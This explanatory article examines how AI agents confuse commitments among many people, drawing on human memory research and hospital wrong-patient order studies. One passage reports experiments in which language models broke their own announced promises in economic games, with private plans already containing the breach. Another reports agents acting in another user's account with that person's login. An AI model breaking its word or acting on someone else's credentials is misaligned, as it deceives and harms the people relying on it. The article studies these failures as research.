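# How many entities an AI agent can track before it mixes up its commitments

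## What a crossed commitment is

A crossed commitment is a promise that an AI agent carries out, changes or drops based on facts, permissions or instructions that belong to somebody else. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act for people as well as answer them, for example by sending a message, changing a booking or issuing a refund. One agent often works for many people and makes promises to a good number of them each day. Psychologists study the same kind of error in human memory, and computer scientists have begun to measure it in language models. The practical question is how the risk grows with the number of people, tasks or promises the agent has to keep apart.

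Suppose a shop's AI assistant has made three promises: to refund Amara $80 once her returned coat reaches the warehouse, to give Ben 15% off his next order because his last one came late, and to deliver Chloe's order by Friday if she confirms her address by Wednesday. When Chloe places a second order, the assistant takes 15% off. The discount is in its records, Chloe is a customer, and the shop does owe her something, but the assistant promised that discount to Ben.

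The customers are entities, which are things of one kind that the agent must keep distinct. Tasks, accounts and promises can be entities too. A binding is the link between an entity and what belongs to it, which lets the agent recall the right item when the entity comes up. Load is the number of entities or bindings the agent must hold at the same time. The load in the shop is three counting customers, or six counting each condition and each action separately, so anyone who gives a load figure has to state what it counts. Interference is the accuracy lost to other material in memory, especially material that resembles what the agent is looking for, as Ben's promise resembles Chloe's.

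Capacity is the load at which accuracy on a stated task falls to a stated level, so a capacity figure can't be interpreted without both. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows how the choice of level can change the result. Each trial lists some number of entities with a one-word obligation for each, adds a block of filler, and asks for one entity's obligation. Capacity here is the load at which recall has fallen halfway from the model's score on a single entity-obligation pair to chance. Across a dozen small models, filler cut the typical capacity roughly in half when the single-pair score came from trials without filler. When that score came from trials with filler, the median model kept 96% of its capacity, even though the recall curves were the same in both calculations.

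### The four slots of a promise

Researchers who design systems of interacting programs have had a notation for promises since the 1990s. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, the group whose norms apply, and the condition that discharges the debt. That version has no separate place for "once the coat arrives". Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, supplied one: debtor x is committed to creditor y that if r holds, x will bring about u. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, use the same four slots for chat assistants, as (agent, creditor, condition, action). The shop's promises then read:

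- (assistant, Amara, her coat reaches the warehouse, refund $80)
- (assistant, Ben, he places his next order, take 15% off)
- (assistant, Chloe, she confirms her address by Wednesday, deliver by Friday)

A crossing can put the wrong thing in any of the slots.

| Wrong slot | What happens in the shop |
| --- | --- |
| Creditor | Chloe gets the 15% that the assistant owes Ben |
| Condition | Amara gets her refund when Ben's return reaches the warehouse |
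| Action | Ben places his order and gets Friday delivery, with no discount |
| Agent | The assistant books a courier that a human colleague had promised to book, and two couriers turn up |

One mistake can show up in two rows. If Chloe gets the discount and her parcel comes on Monday, then Ben's promise went to the wrong creditor and Chloe's own promise ended in the wrong action. To find out whether Ben now gets Friday delivery, one has to ask Ben. Tabi, Husain and Manohar (2026), in *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory*, distinguish two such errors in people's memory for coloured dots. In a symmetric swap two items trade places, while in an asymmetric misattribution one item is put in the wrong place without an exchange. Testing people on a single dot cannot distinguish these errors, so they had people report the colour and location of all three.

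Slots can also change legitimately. Singh's 1999 list of operations includes *assign*, which moves a commitment to another creditor, and *delegate*, which moves it to another debtor. If Ben had passed his discount on to Chloe, the shop's accounts would look exactly as they do after the mistake, and only the history would tell the two apart. (Who may release an agent from a promise is a separate problem.)

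The four slots leave out a commitment's status, among other things. In Singh's lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), a commitment is conditional until its condition holds, detached once it does, and then satisfied or violated. If neither the condition nor the action ever comes about, the commitment expires. An agent has to track the status of every promise as well as who gets what. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a release clause and a time window to the tuple for similar reasons.

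An agent can also mix up whose authority it is acting on. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that serves Bob, finds Alice's airline password in its shared notes and changes Alice's flight instead of Bob's. The agent, the creditor, the condition and the general description of the action ("change the flight") may all be correct, but the agent still changes the wrong account. The action slot therefore has to specify which account to change and whose permission is needed.

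### Where a language model keeps the promises

The promises reach the model as text. A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes which token is likely to come next. Its context is all the text it can read at that step: the shop's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes the surrounding software has added. Developers advertise a maximum context length, but Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that this measures how much text the model can be given, not how many bindings it can recall.

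Most current language models are transformers, networks whose central operation, attention, is a weighted lookup. Each token in the context has a key, a list of numbers that works roughly like a label, and a value, a second list that holds the content to pass on. The token at which the model is working has a query. The network compares the query with every key to get a score *s* for each, turns the scores into weights that add up to one,

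*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ),

and adds up the values in those proportions. A filing cabinet gives back one folder, whereas attention gives back a blend. If the keys for Ben's promise and Chloe's promise are much alike, a query about Chloe draws on both.

Tracking more entities makes this worse. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer in which the chance of copying an entry equals the attention weight on it, and shows that several wrong entries with low weights can together outweigh the right one. If the right entry gets three times the weight of each wrong entry, it has 3/4 of the attention when there is one wrong entry and 3/10 when there are seven. Real models run many such lookups in many layers and can correct for much of this effect, so the calculation shows how tracking more entities could cause errors but does not predict when it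 will.

The model's layers pass along activations, which are long lists of numbers that encode what the model has computed so far. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read facts from these activations. Sometimes the probe finds the right answer in the activations even though the model writes the wrong one.

A model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, such as a refund function or a calendar, and usually with stored memory, notes that software saves and later puts back into the context. According to So and colleagues, this memory turns a stateless model into an assistant. It also adds ways for a binding to fail. The agent might save Ben's discount without Ben's name. The search over saved notes might fetch Ben's note during a chat with Chloe. Or Ben's and Chloe's notes might both be in the context,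 correctly labelled, and the model might still use the wrong one.

### Similar complaints, different faults

Chloe's 15% was a mis-binding, in which the assistant used an item that was present but belonged to another entity. Memory researchers call this a swap error. Bays (2016), in *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, describes it as reporting a different item from the memory set instead of the one the experimenter asked about. Ben, who never got his discount, would make the same complaint if the assistant had forgotten him. But mis-binding and forgetting need largely different fixes, so it is useful to know which one occurred.

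An obvious remedy for mis-binding is to write the owner's name on each item. So and colleagues tested this by giving agents another user's valid login in place of the current user's own. With no owner named, the agents acted in the other person's account in 92 of 305 runs. When each line named its owner and everything else stayed the same, they did so once. Naming the wrong owner brought much of the misuse back. Repeating the right pairing close to the question also helps. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) examined trials in which the small model Qwen2.5-3B picked the wrong candidate. A probe could still recover the right value in 74% of these trials, against 2% by chance. Restating the true pairing just before a distant question took the model from 0 to 399 correct out of 400. Restating the pairing requires already knowing it, so this is more useful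 for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it, but the result does suggest that storage was not the problem.

Omission is the failure to act at all, as when Amara's coat arrives and the agent does nothing. Psychologists study this as prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later while busy with something else. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports a rough equivalent in three language models: compliance with a formatting instruction fell by 2 to 21% when the model also had to solve a task. Compliance fell most for instructions about how to end the answer and hardly at all for instructions to avoid something. Amara needed a trigger, such as a scheduled check on the warehouse log; putting her name on the refund would not have helped. Tang and colleagues call a promise *anchored* when the agent makes the tool call that backs it in the same turn. If the agent has no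 scheduler and will not run again until someone writes to it, then nothing backed "I'll refund you when it arrives" even when the agent wrote it, which is a different fault from forgetting.

Suppose the shop offered Ben 10% and later raised it to 15%. An assistant that then gives him 10% has the right customer but an outdated discount. Guo and colleagues call this *stale binding*. In their example, a user switches from gluten-free to Mediterranean meals. Answering "gluten-free" after the switch is stale, while answering with the user's taste in music confuses two variables.

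In some tests stale values swamp every other kind of wrong value. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave models long lists in which 46 categories, such as visual art or musical instrument, kept receiving new values. They then sorted 9,753 wrong answers to questions about the latest value:

| Wrong answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| An earlier value of the same category | 56.1% |
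| No value at all | 42.5% |
| A value from another category | 0.7% |
| A value that was nowhere in the list | 0.2% |
| A near miss | 0.7% |

(When the question was about the first value, errors within the category were nearly as common, but the wrong value was a later one.) Models almost never mixed up entities here, but that may not hold in the shop, because a discount would suit any customer, whereas a harpsichord is a poor answer to a question about visual art. The arrangement of the text also matters. In one of Guo and colleagues' conditions, where the other variable had changed just before the question and the old value had not been repeated, Qwen2.5-7B gave the other variable's value about as often as a stale one, roughly 16% of the time each.

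Fixing mis-binding can make staleness worse. Wei and colleagues gave several models a note listing each open promise and the person the agent owed it to. For Gemma-4-12B, this raised the share of runs in which the agent carried out a promise that had already ended from 53% to 74%, because the note still listed the promise as open. When the note also recorded the release, the share fell to 32%. Even frontier models have trouble working out the current state from a log. Guo and colleagues tested models on logs of 2,048 warehouse and software-release operations. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Given a snapshot of the final state, both answered all 40 correctly.

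An invented value, such as a $95 refund that appears nowhere, has different causes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists several contributing factors, including errors in the training text, prompts unlike those in training, and computationally hard problems. A shop can catch many invented values by checking that each figure appears in its records, but Chloe's 15% would pass that check because the figure is there under Ben's name.

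A conjunction error combines features of two real items into one that never existed. For example, an assistant that owes Amara a refund and Ben 15% might send Amara a 15% refund. *Merging of long-term memories in an insect* (Martin-Ordas and Smulders, 2015) gives the standard laboratory example, in which people who have studied "inside" and "consult" falsely remember "insult". The similarly named conjunction fallacy has nothing to do with memory. It is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Each slot in a conjunction error looks fine by itself, so catching the error requires checking the whole tuple against the record.

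Last, an agent may have every binding right and still break its promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play simple economic games. Each model saw what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The announcements were in the context, so better memory would not have helped; one would have to change the incentives or the training, or monitor what the agent does. It is less clear whether the models knew they were breaking their word, because the experimenters had assigned the announcements and most models usually gave no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models write a private plan and then make their own announcements. In the games with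 the most broken promises, the plan already contained the breach more than 90% of the time. This is decent evidence against a mix-up, although a written plan is itself model output and may not reflect what produced the choice.

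## Laboratory experiments on human memory and attention

People also make mis-binding errors, and psychologists have measured them for more than forty years. Laboratory experiments have a big advantage over a shop's records because the experimenter chose what each person saw and can check whether a wrong answer belonged to another item. The material is mostly very simple (coloured letters, tilted ellipses, nonsense words), and people usually have to remember it for about a second.

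### Illusory conjunctions

People who look at a red rose with green leaves are rarely aware of swapping the colours. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, studied what happens when people have too little time to look properly. In one of their experiments, which Prinzmetal (1981) had already described in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, people very briefly saw three coloured letters in a row, with black digits on either side. They had to report the digits first and then say whether a particular target, such as a red N, had been there.

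Some displays without a red N contained both the colour red and the letter N, for example a green N, a red X and a blue S. Others contained only one of the two, such as a green N, a brown X and a blue S. Someone who misread a colour would report a red N about equally often in either case, but people reported one on 35% of the displays with both parts and 22% of the displays with one. When the red N was there, they reported it 68% of the time. The 13-point gap is a rough estimate of how often people joined the red of the X to the shape of the N, an error Treisman and Schmidt called an illusory conjunction. The 22% rate shows how hard the task was even when the parts could not be recombined into a red N.

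Their explanation was feature-integration theory, which *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) had set out two years earlier. In this theory, the visual system registers colours, shapes and orientations separately, across the whole scene at once. Attention then moves from place to place and joins the features at each one into a single object. If the display vanishes too soon, or if the digits take up the viewer's attention, some features are not joined properly and may combine at random. Attention has more places to visit when there are more items, so errors should increase with load. Hall, Pastore and colleagues (2000) report that errors do increase with the size of the array.

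The main evidence that attention was responsible for the illusory conjunctions was that they disappeared when Treisman and Schmidt dropped the digit task. But other conditions changed too. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, point out that people in the easier version also knew in advance where the target would appear. *Illusory conjunctions: Does inattention really matter?* adds that the exposure time and the wait before answering differed. *Demystifying visual awareness* offers a more mundane explanation, which is that the experimenters adjusted the display time until the task was hard but not hopeless, and at that setting people tend to make the most obvious errors, in this case putting a real colour on the wrong letter.

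Several of Henderson and McClelland's early experiments failed to produce the effect, and they got it reliably only after closely copying an experiment from 1989. When people reported the coloured letter before the digits, the effect vanished in one experiment and shrank in another, where people learned the order only after the display had gone. Because some of the effect remained in the second experiment, Henderson and McClelland conclude that memory slips while people report the digits can't explain all of these errors. They also argue that most of the illusory conjunctions in the literature come from crowding, in which nearby items interfere with each other however much attention the viewer has available.

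The errors appear to be real. *The eye that binds* found them in most participants, though individuals differed widely. In Prinzmetal's experiment, twelve people looked for a plus sign among rows of circles. When a display contained a separate vertical and horizontal line, they reported a plus 22% of the time if the lines were in the same row and 15% if the lines were equally far apart but in different rows. With two lines of the same orientation, which can't form a plus, the figures were 7% and 5%. People were more likely to combine parts that they saw as belonging to one group. Five of the twelve said, unprompted, that they had sometimes seen more pluses or lines than the experimenter had told them to expect.

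### Conjunction errors after minutes instead of moments

People make similar errors in memory long after the display has gone. Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran (1992), in *Memory-conjunction errors*, give the example of a man who had just met a Mr. Gillcrest and a Mr. Rosemond and called one of them "Mr. Rosecrest". In their experiment, 48 students spent about 20 minutes learning 24 two-syllable nonsense words. After 15 minutes on an unrelated task, the students circled the words they recognised on a new list. They circled 93% of the words they had studied. They also circled 33% of the words that combined syllables from two studied words, slightly more than three times their error rate for words with one old syllable and one new one.

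Warning people made them more cautious but no better at recognising which syllables belonged together. Another 24 students heard beforehand that some words would be recombinations and that they shouldn't circle those. They circled fewer recombined words (19%) but also fewer of the words they had studied (84%), and they still circled recombined words about three times as often as half-new ones.

Error rates were even higher for faces. People studied six drawings, and about 45 minutes later they accepted 46% of the faces that combined the hair and mouth of one drawing with the eyes and nose of another. Their confidence averaged 3.6 on a scale where 3 meant "fairly confident" and 4 "very confident". A further experiment added completely new faces. People accepted 52% of the recombined faces, 19% of the half-new ones and 13% of the new ones. One familiar half raised acceptance only slightly,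 so vague familiarity can't easily explain the jump when both halves were familiar.

These high rates come from recognition tests, in which the experimenter supplies the wrong combination and the person only has to agree to it. When Reinitz and colleagues had people write down 18 sentences like "The lawyer saw the bear" from memory, 13 of 24 people combined nouns from two sentences at least once, but the average was only 0.8 such errors per person, against 8.9 correct sentences. A colleague who asks "Chloe's the one with 15% off, isn't she?" also supplies a combination to agree to, and the results suggest that this is a riskier way to check than asking what Chloe is due. None of these experiments varied the number of items, so they don't show how fast conjunction errors increase with load.

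### Seven, four or no fixed number

The best-known capacity figure for human memory is George Miller's "seven, plus or minus two", from 1956. People can repeat back roughly seven digits or words after hearing them once. Miller counted in chunks, which are familiar groups that a person treats as one unit, so the four digits of a well-known year count as one chunk. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that people reach seven by grouping items and silently rehearsing them, and that the limit is closer to four when an experiment prevents both. We can't infer from either number how many customers a shop assistant can keep track of, because remembering which discount belongs to which customer is harder than reciting the discounts.

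Steven Luck and Edward Vogel's 1997 experiments bear more directly on binding. People saw an array of objects, then a blank screen, then a second array, and had to say whether anything had changed. Luck and Vogel put the limit at about four objects. Schneegans and Bays (2018) recount in *New perspectives on binding in visual working memory* that people did just as well when each object could change in any of four features as when it could change in only one. Luck and Vogel also found that people did no worse when each object had two colours instead of one. They concluded that memory stores whole objects. On that view, binding takes no extra capacity, because anyone who remembers an object also remembers its features.

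Later work has cast doubt on this conclusion. At least five studies failed to replicate the result for two-coloured objects, and generally found that two colours were no easier to remember in one object than in two. Hardman and Cowan repeated the four-feature experiment in 2015 and found that extra features made changes harder to spot. Schneegans and Bays consider the whole-object view poorly supported. Grouping features into objects does help somewhat, however, since people remember three coloured arrows better than three black arrows and three coloured discs. For a shop with three promises of several parts each, this suggests that neither the number of promises nor the number of parts is quite the right measure of load.

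Researchers also disagree about whether memory has a fixed number of slots. In the model of Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck, people typically have two or three slots, each of which can hold one object and its features. With only one object to remember, a person can store several copies and average them, which makes the memory more precise. Once there are as many objects as slots, an additional object isn't stored, so it doesn't make memory of the others less precise. In the rival view, people divide a limited resource among all the objects, so each additional object reduces every object's share and makes memory of it less precise, however many there already are.

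Schneegans and Bays (2016), in *No fixed item limit in visuospatial working memory*, tested the slot and shared-resource views by showing eight people one, two, four or eight coloured discs for two seconds. A second later, one of the colours appeared in the centre, and people pointed to where that disc had been. Their aim got worse as the number of discs increased, even after allowing for trials where they pointed to the wrong disc. It kept getting worse between four and eight discs, where the slot model predicts no further loss. On trials where they went for the right disc, they also took longer to start moving when there were more discs. This is good evidence against two or three fixed slots, though the study was small and researchers still disagree about the general question. If the shared-resource view is right, the number of items people can remember also depends on how accurate the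 answer has to be.

### Splitting answers into target, swap and guess

When people answer by pointing to a colour on a wheel, they almost never hit the exact colour. The experimenter has to decide whether an answer that is far off is a poor memory of the right item, a decent memory of the wrong one or just a guess. Zhang and Luck counted only the first and last of these possibilities, so any swap in their data would have looked like a guess. Bays, Catalao and Husain added a term for swaps in 2009, and most later studies have used their model:

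*p*(*x̂*) = *α* *φ*(*x̂* − *x*) + (*β*/*m*) Σᵢ *φ*(*x̂* − *y*ᵢ) + *γ*/360

The symbols are:

- *x̂* is the person's answer, as a position in degrees on the colour wheel, and *p*(*x̂*) is the probability per degree of an answer there.
- *x* is the true colour of the item the experimenter asked about, the target.
- *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the colours of the other *m* items.
- *φ* is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at zero. Its width, *σ*, describes how imprecise the person's memory is.
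- *α*, *β* and *γ* are the proportions of answers that come from the target, from another item and from guessing. They add up to one.

The division by 360 spreads guesses evenly over the wheel, and the division by *m* spreads swaps evenly over the other items.

Suppose someone sees four discs and has to report a colour that sits at 0° on the wheel. The other three colours are at 100°, 180° and 260°. Let *α* be 0.75, *β* 0.15, *γ* 0.10 and *σ* 20°. The bell curve is then about 0.020 per degree at its peak and practically zero 100° away. Now the person answers 100°, exactly the colour of another disc. The target term contributes almost nothing. The swap term contributes 0.15/3 × 0.020, or about 0.0010, and the guess term 0.10/360, or about 0.0003. The chance that this answer was a swap is therefore 0.0010 out of 0.0013, or 78% before rounding. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

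| Answer | From the target | Swap | Guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0°, the right colour | 98% | under 1% | 2% |
| 50°, halfway to another disc's colour | 67% | 4% | 28% |
| 100°, another disc's colour | under 1% | 78% | 22% |

In practice, experimenters have only the answers, so they use a computer to search for the values of *α*, *β*, *γ* and *σ* that make the full set of answers most probable. This gives an estimate of how often swaps happen over many trials. As the bottom row shows, experimenters can't tell from this estimate whether any one answer was a swap, even when it matches another item perfectly.

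A version of the model with swaps and no guessing best fitted the data from the pointing experiment. Swaps were rare with two discs and significantly more common with eight. When Schneegans and Bays added guessing back in, it accounted for at most about 6% of any person's answers. Swaps were also evident without any model, because with eight discs people's answers clustered around the positions of the other discs more than expected by chance.

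### How swaps increase with load

The estimates depend on the shape of the curve *φ*. Bays showed that people's errors have a sharper peak and longer tails than the usual bell curve, and that fitting the wrong shape can cause swaps to be counted as guesses. His alternative makes no assumption about the shape. It measures how tightly all the answers cluster around the feature of each item on the screen, from zero for no clustering to one for a perfect match. The target's score divided by the sum of all the items' scores estimates the share of answers that were about the target. If the target scores 0.60 and the other three items score 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the sum is 0.80, so an estimated three quarters of the answers were about the target and a quarter were swaps.

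Bays applied this method to more than 100,000 trials from nine published studies. Swaps made up less than 2% of answers when people had to remember two items and 37% when they had to remember eight. An earlier analysis of many studies had estimated 16.5% for eight items, and on Bays's data the older method gave significantly lower figures from four items upwards. By either method, people give more answers that belong to a different item as the number of items grows, and their memories also become vaguer. This is the most direct evidence that mis-binding itself increases with load in people.

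It is harder to say how much of the growth in swaps comes from the number of items. Screens have a fixed size, so eight items usually sit closer together than two, and items close to the target were most likely to replace it. Nine of the twelve separate experiments showed clear evidence of swaps at their highest load. One of the other three had by far the widest spacing relative to the size of its items, and its estimated swap rate was about zero. Bays found that swaps increased with load both for the target's nearest neighbours and for items further away, but even nearest neighbours were closer together on average in the fuller displays. Adding customers with similar names and orders may well cause an assistant more mix-ups than adding the same number of customers who have little in common.

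Williams, Robinson and Brady (2022), in *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of "Swaps" in Visual Working Memory Experiments*, object to all such estimates, including Bays's. They fitted two models to the same simulated answers. Both fitted well, but the estimated swap rate was 9% under the 2009 model and 20% under a rival. The 2009 model treats answers that land far from every item as guesses, while the rival treats them as very noisy memories, some of them of the wrong item. Bays's method also counts part of this scatter as swaps. It assumes that remembering one item doesn't distort the memory of another, and it can return a negative swap rate when that assumption fails.

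The methods agree fairly well when memory is strong but disagree when it is weak. This is a problem for studying load, since memory is weakest when there is most to remember. The increase with load seems reliable, but the figure of 37% is much less so. A test on an AI agent avoids part of this problem because the agent answers with a name or an amount rather than a point on a wheel. But an agent that has lost track and picks a customer at random from its list will still produce what looks like a swap.

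### What causes a swap

In *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability*, McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022) set out to separate three explanations for why people report the wrong item from memory. A person might store the wrong pairing of cue and item, store the right pairing but remember the cue too vaguely to find the item, or forget the item and report another one as a guess.

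In their first experiment, ten people saw six ellipses arranged around a circle. A second after the ellipses disappeared, a line appeared with the same tilt as one of them, and people had to move a dot to where that ellipse had been. On some trials, the researchers made the ellipses rounder so that their tilt was harder to remember. If swaps, in which people report the location of the wrong ellipse, come from vague memory of the cue, rounder ellipses should produce more of them, and they did. On other trials, people saw a location and reported the tilt, which revealed how imprecise their memory for tilt was. The researchers used those errors to simulate how often a blurred memory of the wrong ellipse would match the cue better than a blurred memory of the right one. The simulation, which had no adjustable parameters, predicted the actual rate of swaps.

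McMaster and colleagues conclude that the links between features may be intact when a swap occurs, and that the person looks up the wrong item because its cue is similar to the right one's. This also counts against the idea that people choose another item as a fallback when they have forgotten the right one. However, simple blurring doesn't fully explain swaps. In a later experiment that used location as the cue, people were surprisingly likely to report the item directly opposite the right one, even though several others were closer.

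In *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024) looked for when these errors arise in the brains of two macaque monkeys. The monkeys saw one colour above another. After a delay, a cue showed which of the two to report, and after a second delay they looked at the matching colour on a wheel. One monkey swapped, reporting the uncued colour, on roughly 8 to 19% of trials, and the other did so on 4 to 8%. The researchers recorded from dozens of sites across the brain during the task and worked out what the activity should look like if the monkey remembered the two colours in the right places and if it had them reversed.

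Before the cue, activity on trials that ended in a swap clearly showed reversed colours in only 3 of 13 sessions with one monkey and 2 of 10 with the other. After the cue, activity on these trials matched either a wrong choice of colour or a misreading of the cue in 12 of the 13 sessions and 9 of the 10. So the monkeys mostly seem to have held the right pairs and then selected the wrong one. A second analysis found some evidence of reversed colours before the cue in one monkey, so storage errors probably also play a part. The selection errors loosely parallel the language-model result of Karim and colleagues, whose probe could usually recover the right value on trials where the model had answered with the wrong one. The experiment used only two monkeys and two colours, so it provides little evidence about load.

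In an older experiment, *Forgetting What Was Where*, Pertzov, Dong and colleagues (2012) showed 26 adults between one and five pictures of everyday objects on a touchscreen. A second later the objects reappeared in new places, and people dragged each one back to where it had been. Placement errors increased steadily with the number of objects, and misplaced objects tended to end up where other objects had been. In follow-up experiments with varying delays, these swaps accounted for a significant part of what people forgot over time. Pertzov and colleagues conclude that people remember the objects and the places but lose the connection between them. A vague cue explains these swaps less naturally than it explains swaps between ellipses, because few people would confuse a ball with a butterfly. Swaps probably have more than one cause, and which one matters most probably depends on how similar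 the items are.

### Keeping track of where but not which

The items in all of these experiments stay still. In 1988, Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm introduced a version with moving items, now called multiple-object tracking. Ten identical objects appear on a screen, and a few flash to mark them as targets. Then all ten move at random. Because the objects look the same, people can identify the targets only by following them from the start. Pylyshyn and Storm found that people could track up to five targets.

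People are better at tracking where targets are than which target is which. Todd Horowitz and colleagues showed this in 2007 with moving cartoon animals that were hidden at the end. Estimated capacity ranged across experiments from 2.3 to 3.4 items when people had to point out where all the targets were, and from 1.4 to 2.6 when they had to find a particular animal, such as the zebra. Capacity was lower on the second task in every experiment. Pertzov and colleagues cite similar findings that people can track targets' locations without noticing that a target's appearance, or even its identity, has changed.

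An assistant could fail in the same way. It might correctly report that three promises are open and due this week, but be unable to identify which customer gets the refund. Counting the open promises would not reveal this error, so a useful test has to include a question about each specific promise.

Spotorno, Evans and Jackson (2018), in *Remembering Who Was Where*, used a task a little closer to social life. They showed people up to four faces, all smiling or all angry, and then had them drag one of the faces, now with a neutral expression, back to its place. People were more accurate when the faces had been smiling, and when the face was the one they had looked at last. How well someone remembers who was where evidently depends on more than the number of people.

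### Seconds, minutes and days

None of these experiments comes close to the time over which a shop has to keep a promise, and the ones with the longest delays are not the ones that varied load:

| Experiment | What people had to remember | Delay | Did the number of items vary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schneegans and Bays (2016) | 1 to 8 coloured discs | 1 second | Yes |
| Pertzov and colleagues, first experiment | 1 to 5 objects | 1 second | Yes |
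| Spotorno and colleagues, first experiment | 1 to 4 faces | 1 second | Yes |
| Spotorno and colleagues, second experiment | 4 faces | 1 to 6 seconds | No |
| McMaster and colleagues, first experiment | 6 ellipses | 1 second | No |
| Reinitz and colleagues, nonsense words | 24 words | about 15 minutes | No |
| Reinitz and colleagues, faces | 6 faces | about 45 minutes | No |

Extending the curve from the top rows to delays of several days would be a mistake. Over a second or two, a person can hold the items actively in mind. Over days, they have to store the promise in memory and retrieve it later, and the limits on doing that may be quite different. People can easily remember more than four birthdays, for example. Mix-ups still happen at longer delays. Devitt (2015) notes that people occasionally merge details from separate memories and accept the result as something that really happened.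 But this doesn't show how often such errors occur when a person is keeping five promises as opposed to twenty.

The experimenters also always prompted people to answer, by showing a colour, a location or a list of words. The assistant may get no such prompt when a coat reaches a warehouse and Amara's refund comes due. Remembering the refund at that point takes prospective memory, so someone could do perfectly on every task in the table and still forget it. The experiments also don't test for stale bindings, because people never had to keep track of changes to an item during a trial, such as a discount being raised from 10% to 15% or cancelled.

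The experiments deliberately used arbitrary material, such as discs that were blue for no reason. In a shop, Ben gets a discount because his last order came late, and a reason like that may help a person remember whose discount it is. People at work can also write things down, but they face interruptions and long gaps, and their customers resemble one another in more ways than discs do. The laboratory rates may therefore be too high or too low for a shop.

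The findings about causes probably generalize better than the rates, because they concern how a person finds one item among others, not how long they have held it. If vague cues produce swaps, it makes sense to test an assistant at several loads with customers who have similar names or orders. An experiment to learn how many obligations a person can keep track of over days would have to assign people different numbers of promises to different recipients, let a week pass without reminders, and record separately what they forgot and what they did for the wrong person.

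## Mix-ups among people at work

Hospitals have already collected some of the data that such an experiment would produce. A doctor on a ward may have ten patients, each needing different tests and drugs, and order them on a computer that records who ordered what, for whom and when. A doctor who orders Mr Khan's blood thinner for Mr Kahn has made a crossed commitment of the same kind as Chloe's discount, but the consequences can be far worse. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff allowed to die because they had opened another patient's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order.

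### Counting wrong-patient orders

Hospitals used to learn about wrong-patient orders mainly from staff who chose to report them. In data from 2003, 120 hospitals averaged nine such reports each over seven months. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, found a way to count these errors using data from the ordering system. Their retract-and-reorder measure counts cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next ten minutes. A clinician who does this has probably just noticed that the first order was for the wrong patient.

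To check the measure, the researchers contacted clinicians within 6 to 12 hours and asked what had happened. Of the 223 events it had flagged, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders, and later checks elsewhere found up to 81%. Adelman and colleagues then used the measure to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders on the wrong patient in 2009, or about 1,300 per hospital. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2723* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. One in six clinicians had made the error, and one in 37 hospitalised patients had an order placed for them by mistake.

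Of the cases the measure flagged, 76% were real errors. That figure doesn't account for the errors it missed, and it must miss some, because it counts an error only if the person who made it notices within ten minutes. For this reason, a National Quality Forum reviewer objected that the measure's link to errors that reach patients was unclear. Rates at six hospitals and health systems ranged from 64 to 163 per 100,000 orders, and some of that variation could reflect how quickly staff catch their mistakes.

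Wrong-patient orders are also a small share of the orders that clinicians cancel. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians at one large health system cancelled 385,965 orders within half an hour of placing them over one year. They re-placed 3% of these for a different patient and 29% for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose. Some of those changes were probably second thoughts rather than mistakes, but clinicians seem to get the action slot (what to order) wrong considerably more often than the creditor slot (which patient it is for).

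### One open record or up to four

If people mix up patients because they are dealing with several at once, an obvious safeguard is to let them open only one record at a time, as US safety guidance recommended in 2016. Clinicians had described switching to another patient's record to deal with an interruption, then placing the next order without switching back.

Adelman's group tested the idea in a randomised trial of 3,356 clinicians at a large New York health system, published in *JAMA* in 2019. From October 2015 to April 2017, the researchers limited 1,669 clinicians to one open record and let the other 1,687 open up to four at once. They counted errors per order session, a series of orders that a clinician places for one patient, and recorded almost 4.5 million sessions.

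| Setting | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, one record | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, up to four | Sessions in the freer group with only one record open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 66.2% |
| Emergency | 157.8 | 161.3 | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 83.4% |

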